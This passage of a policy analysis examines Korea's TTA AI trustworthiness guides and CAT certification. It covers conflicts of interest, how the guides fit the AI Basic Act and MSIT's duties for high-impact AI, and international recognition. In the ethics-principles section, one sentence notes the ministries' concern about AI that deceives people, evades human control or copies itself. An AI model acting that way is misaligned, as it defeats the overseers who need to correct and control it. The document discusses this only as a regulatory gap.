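TTA both helps write the criteria and judges products against them, with ministry funding for much of the work. This arrangement has advantages. Whoever drafted a vague requirement is well placed to explain its purpose, and problems found in examinations can inform the next edition. It can also make certificates more consistent. Shin and colleagues criticised existing schemes because examiners mostly settled the test items by agreement with the client, and called for a common standard. A fixed list from one national body reduces the room for such bargaining, though the 11 requirements for LLM42 suggest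 that some selection still goes on.

The risks are fairly ordinary and don't depend on anyone behaving badly. An organisation that wrote the criteria has less reason than an outsider to conclude that they miss something important, such as privacy. TTA is also a membership body, so a company that takes part in its standards work may later apply for a certificate. Separate policy and certification teams help with day-to-day independence, but both answer to the same management, which presumably wants the scheme to grow.

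Muhayu and 42Maru both describe the scheme's purpose as improving the trustworthiness and competitiveness of Korean AI companies. A demanding certificate can serve both aims by helping a good product sell, but the aims conflict when a prominent Korean company deserves to fail. After the Gyeonggi award, TTA's chairman, Seung-hyun Son, promised to "spare no effort" in supporting institutions and companies that want to meet international standards. General guidance is harmless, but if TTA gave an applicant detailed help with its governance system and then certified it, TTA would partly be judging its own advice.

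TTA could split the roles, as the Korean Standards Association does by leaving the tests to another firm. That wouldn't remove every conflict of interest, because a testing firm also wants to keep its customers. An easier step would be for TTA to publish a short report with each certificate, listing the version examined, the requirements applied, the tests run and any weaknesses found. It could also publish yearly figures on how many applicants fail.

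## What standing do the guides and CAT have under the AI Basic Act and internationally?

The AI Basic Act doesn't make TTA's guides or CAT compulsory. The general guide still has some influence, because MSIT used it as a main reference for its advice on the Act's duties for high-impact AI. CAT has less standing, because a certificate doesn't count as compliance with those duties and no foreign government or certification body seems to recognise it.

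### Standards and certificates in the Act

Article 14 lets the government issue, revise, withdraw and promote standards for AI technology, training data and trustworthiness, and support private standards work. The government may also publish standards and encourage companies to follow them, according to a Vietnamese summary of the law, the Ministry of Justice Electronic Portal's *The Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence of the Republic of Korea* (2025). The article doesn't let the government require compliance, so TTA's group standard would still be voluntary if MSIT published it under Article 14.

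Article 30 matters most for CAT. Its title is "Support for verification and certification of AI safety and trustworthiness" in the Ministry of Science and ICT's English version of the amended Act (2026). The article leaves certification to organisations outside the ministry, as DLA Piper also describes it, and TTA's scheme fits that description. As enacted in January 2025, the article also appears to say that companies should try to have high-impact AI verified or certified before offering it, and that public bodies that want to use such AI should give certified products priority consideration. Neither duty makes certification mandatory. The National Assembly has since amended the Act, so suppliers would need to check the current wording before relying on either provision.

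A separate rule on public purchasing, which doesn't involve CAT, may be worth more to suppliers. The amended Article 16(3) requires public bodies to give priority consideration to AI products and services when they buy. According to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), a client note on the draft decree, the products that qualify are those that the Korea AI and Software Industry Association confirms as using AI, plus any that MSIT adds by notice. The draft decree was due to take effect on 21 July 2026.

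The association only has to confirm that a product contains AI, not whether it is trustworthy. In 2021 the government considered giving certified products priority in public purchasing. MSIT could still give them this priority by listing CAT holders in a notice, but the draft does not link CAT to purchasing priority.

### Five duties for high-impact AI

High-impact AI means a system that may significantly affect life, safety or basic rights and is used in a listed field. The fields, in the translation CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), are:

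- energy, drinking water and nuclear safety
- health care and medical devices
- biometric analysis for criminal investigations
- judgements such as hiring and loan assessment
- transport
- public bodies' decisions that affect citizens
- student assessment in schools

The government can add to this list by decree. TTA's sector guides cover about half of it, but TTA has no separate guide for loans, school assessment, energy, water or nuclear safety.

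A company decides for itself whether its system is high-impact, and may ask MSIT if it isn't sure. If the system is high-impact, the company must meet the duties in Article 34, which cover risk management, explanations, user protection, human oversight and record-keeping. The national AI council can add others. MSIT may set out the details in a notice, but under Article 34(2) it can only recommend that companies follow that notice.

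Article 27 of the enforcement decree requires a company to publish the main points of its plans for risk management, explanations and user protection, either on its website or at its premises. It must also publish the name and contact details of the person overseeing the AI. It may leave out trade secrets, and for five years it must keep evidence of what it did.

Article 27 doesn't mention TTA or CAT. Article 34(3) lets a company count equivalent measures it has already taken, but only measures taken under other laws, which the decree lists in an annex. CAT is voluntary, so a CAT certificate doesn't qualify.

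### How TTA's guide enters the picture

MSIT's operator-duty guideline is non-binding advice on how to meet Article 34. Its three main references are TTA's development guide, NIST's risk framework and the EU AI Act. MSIT says it chose the TTA guide because the guide is practical, suits Korean industry and builds on the government's own ethics standards.

The guideline matches parts of each reference to the five duties. In the numbering of the 2023 standard, the TTA column looks like this in a copy posted on a Korean AI law website:

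| Duty under Article 34 | Matching TTA requirements |
|---|---|
| Risk management | 01 Risk management<br>02 AI governance<br>15 Explanation of the service's scope |
| Explanation of results, main criteria and training data | 05 Detailed information about the data<br>11 Explanation of the model |
| User protection | 03 Plan for testing trustworthiness<br>06 Abnormal data (only the part on defence against attacks)<br>10 Defences against attacks on the model<br>13 Safe mode and alerts |
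| Human oversight | 13 Safe mode and alerts |
| Documentation | 04 Traceability and change history |

Five of the 15 requirements don't appear. They are the three on bias in the data, the model and the implementation (07, 09 and 12), the one on open-source libraries (08), and the one on explanations that users understand (14). Leaving out 14 is odd, because one of the five duties is about explaining things to users.

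The gap on bias probably comes from how the Act divides up the duties, none of which is specifically about fairness. Risk management still has to cover threats to basic rights, including discrimination, and the guideline tells companies to check whether a system's benefits and risks fall unevenly on different groups. In one of its examples, an ethics team checks a chatbot for biased answers. But a recruiter who used the table to decide which parts of TTA's guide to read would skip the parts that matter most for hiring.

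A company that has worked through TTA's guide still has a fair amount to do, because MSIT's guideline fills some of that guide's gaps from the other two references. For risk management, MSIT adds NIST's points on how much risk an organisation will tolerate and whether a project should go ahead. For human oversight, it adds safe retirement of a system. The guideline also has separate advice for companies that build on open-source models. They can't inspect how the model was made, so MSIT suggests that they look up its known weaknesses, concentrate on testing inputs and outputs, and be ready to switch to another model.

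MSIT also borrows a scoring method from TTA's 2024 risk framework for general-purpose AI. Each risk gets a score from 1 to 3 on three scales: how far the system departs from its goals and from human values, when the harm would appear, and how widely it would spread. Multiplying the three gives a total between 1 and 27. The method is quick, but it doesn't score likelihood, even though MSIT tells companies in the guideline to assess how often a harm may occur. It also understates severe harms that affect few people. If harm to individuals or small groups scores 1 for spread, as seems to be the intention, the total can't exceed 3 × 3 × 1 = 9, even if the AI contributes to someone's death.

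### What a certificate is worth to a company under the Act

Muhayu's AI interviewer, Monster, has a CAT certificate. It is probably high-impact AI because it is used in hiring. The records Muhayu assembled for TTA should help it with risk management and explanations. But even with the certificate, Muhayu still has to publish its plans, name the person in charge of oversight and keep the evidence for five years. MSIT could also still find fault with a certified product.

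CAT could be useful for one part of the guideline, where MSIT says that companies above a certain size should have their work assessed by an independent internal team or by an outside body that verifies or certifies AI. CAT looks like a natural candidate for the outside assessment, though the guideline doesn't name it. An internal team would also meet the recommendation, so even a large company that follows it may never need a certificate.

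Certificates are also of limited use to companies further down the supply chain. A company that offers a service using someone else's high-impact system can rely on what the developer has done about risks, explanations and user protection, as long as it doesn't significantly change the system's functions. However, a company that builds a high-impact system on a general-purpose model counts as a developer. If a lender built a loan-assessment tool on 42Maru's LLM42, for example, the lender would take on the developer's duties for that tool. LLM42's CAT certificate might reassure the lender about the model, but it wouldn't fulfil any of those duties.

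### Paperwork, fines and accountability

The most direct criticism of these duties comes from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that tends to favour light technology regulation. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy*, written before the decree was final, objects that Articles 33 to 35 burden companies with self-assessments, documentation and reports without showing whether their AI works well. ITIF recommends that each ministry set measurable outcomes for AI in its field. The Korea Research Institute of Standards and Science, the national measurement institute, would then design the tests, and the AI Safety Institute would evaluate systems already in use. ITIF's recommendations for testing give TTA no role, although TTA already tests and certifies AI.

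ITIF's point is fair and applies to TTA's guides as much as to the Act, but measurable outcomes are harder to set than ITIF suggests. In hiring, someone would first have to choose between competing measures of fairness. Records, unlike test scores, can also help explain individual failures. If an AI wrongly refuses someone a loan, a log of what it did and who was supposed to check it may be the only way to find out what went wrong.

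The government has mostly responded by making the duties cheaper to meet. When MSIT announced the draft decree in November 2025, it described the decree as a way to ease the burden on companies while securing transparency, according to Asia Business Daily's *Generative and High-Impact AI Must Be Clearly Labeled as 'AI'*. Under the operator-duty guideline, existing staff can take on risk management part-time, and a company can cite its existing internal documents instead of writing new ones. MSIT may also help smaller firms carry out the required measures and assess the impact of their AI. These steps address the complaint about cost but do little for accountability, because reducing the cost of a report doesn't make it better at showing whether a system works.

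Enforcement is also light for now. ITIF had asked for a grace period in which companies would get warnings instead of fines, and MSIT has promised one of at least a year from when the Act took effect. ITIF lists three failures that lead to penalties: not telling users about AI, not appointing a domestic representative, and disobeying a corrective order. Poor risk management isn't on that list, so it would probably lead to a fine only if the company ignored an order to fix it. A certificate is of little use for the duty to tell users about AI, because a company meets that duty simply by telling them. The duty applies to generative AI as well as high-impact AI, as the law firm Cooley explains in *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026).

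### New ethics principles, old guides

On 21 August 2026, the ministries concerned (관계부처 합동) jointly issued new AI ethics principles under Article 27 of the Act. Like the 2020 standards, they aren't binding. They set out three values (human dignity, the common good of society and the sustainability of humanity) and, under these, seven principles: human-centredness, privacy, fairness and inclusiveness, accountability, safety, reliability and transparency. The ministries want ethical standards and guidance for particular fields to build on them.

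TTA's guides build on the older standards and only partly fit the new principles. They contain plenty of material on fairness, accountability, safety and transparency. Privacy is now a separate principle, but the guides refer developers to another agency's checklist for it.

TTA's guides and the ministries' principles differ most on reliability. TTA usually uses the Korean word 신뢰성 to mean trustworthiness as a whole, but the ministries use it for one of their seven principles and translate it as "Reliability". Under this principle, developers and others involved with an AI system must set a minimum level of performance suited to its purpose, then keep the system at that level under its intended conditions. Of the 20 statements that make up the seven principles, this is the only one phrased as a "must". The ministries sensibly explain that an error that hardly matters in a convenience feature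 may be unacceptable where someone's rights or safety are at stake. TTA's guides largely leave performance out, so a developer who follows them could overlook this requirement.

The principles also address problems that have become more pressing as AI systems act more independently. Under them, an AI should stay within its intended purpose and permissions, and people should avoid depending on it too much. In their notes on safety, the ministries mention AI that deceives people, evades human control or copies itself. The general guide was written in 2023, and its safe mode and alerts do little to address any of these problems.

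TTA doesn't seem to have revised the guides since August. The ministries have promised their own self-check list, and the operator-duty guideline already has one for high-impact AI. Without coordination, a Korean developer could end up with three overlapping lists, each using 신뢰성 slightly differently. It would be simplest to revise TTA's guide first and derive the shorter lists from it.

### Who does what in Korea

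TTA shares this field with several other organisations:

| Organisation | Main role |
|---|---|
| MSIT | Administers the Act and issues the operator-duty guideline |
| TTA | Helps write the guides, adopts the group standard and runs CAT |
| AI Safety Institute | Studies AI risks and ways to evaluate safety |
| ETRI | Does research and leads some international standards work |
| Korean Standards Association | Certifies companies' AI management and runs the AI+ scheme |
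| Korea AI and Software Industry Association | Confirms which products use AI, for public purchasing |

The AI Safety Institute overlaps with TTA the most. Under Article 12 of the Act, the institute's tasks include research on evaluation methods and standardisation. The institute could reasonably develop tests for serious risks, and TTA could apply them to products. However, the Act doesn't require TTA to use the institute's methods, and CAT's published criteria don't mention them.

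### International standards and recognition

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly run SC 42, the committee that writes international AI standards. Korea's most visible recent success there is ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, an overview of AI testing that ETRI announced as a historic first. It is a technical specification (TS), which ISO and IEC use when a subject isn't ready for a full standard, and it doesn't set a passing score for products. Even so, it gives testers in different countries a common starting point, which would help CAT.

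SC 42 also plans a standard on conformity assessment, ISO/IEC 42007. Conformity assessment means checking whether a product or organisation meets stated requirements, as CAT does. This standard could matter more to TTA than the one on testing, because it covers how to design a certification scheme. If TTA aligned CAT with it, foreign buyers could at least see how the scheme works, though they would still have no obligation to accept its certificates.

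For a company that wants a certificate foreign customers will recognise, the obvious alternative is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems. Such a system consists of the policies, responsibilities and routine checks an organisation uses to manage its AI. Certification bodies in many countries, including the Korean Standards Association, issue certificates for the standard. Customers abroad can look it up and see what the holder had to do. National accreditation bodies can also vouch for the certifiers, which helps a Korean certificate gain acceptance abroad.

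However, a 42001 certificate covers the organisation and provides little information about any one product. CAT's product certificates are more relevant to buyers because TTA assesses a particular model or service. CAT's governance category is much closer to 42001. Digital Today reported that TTA assessed Gyeonggi Province against an international standard, but the result isn't an international certificate because TTA alone decided what was enough to pass.

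CAT does not appear to have a mutual recognition agreement, under which another country would accept TTA's certificate in place of its own. The crosswalk with NIST is not such an agreement, because it only compares two documents. In Europe, neither CAT nor a 42001 certificate replaces the conformity assessment that the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems. A Korean company selling a hiring tool there could reuse much of the evidence it gathered for TTA, but it would still have to go through the European procedure.
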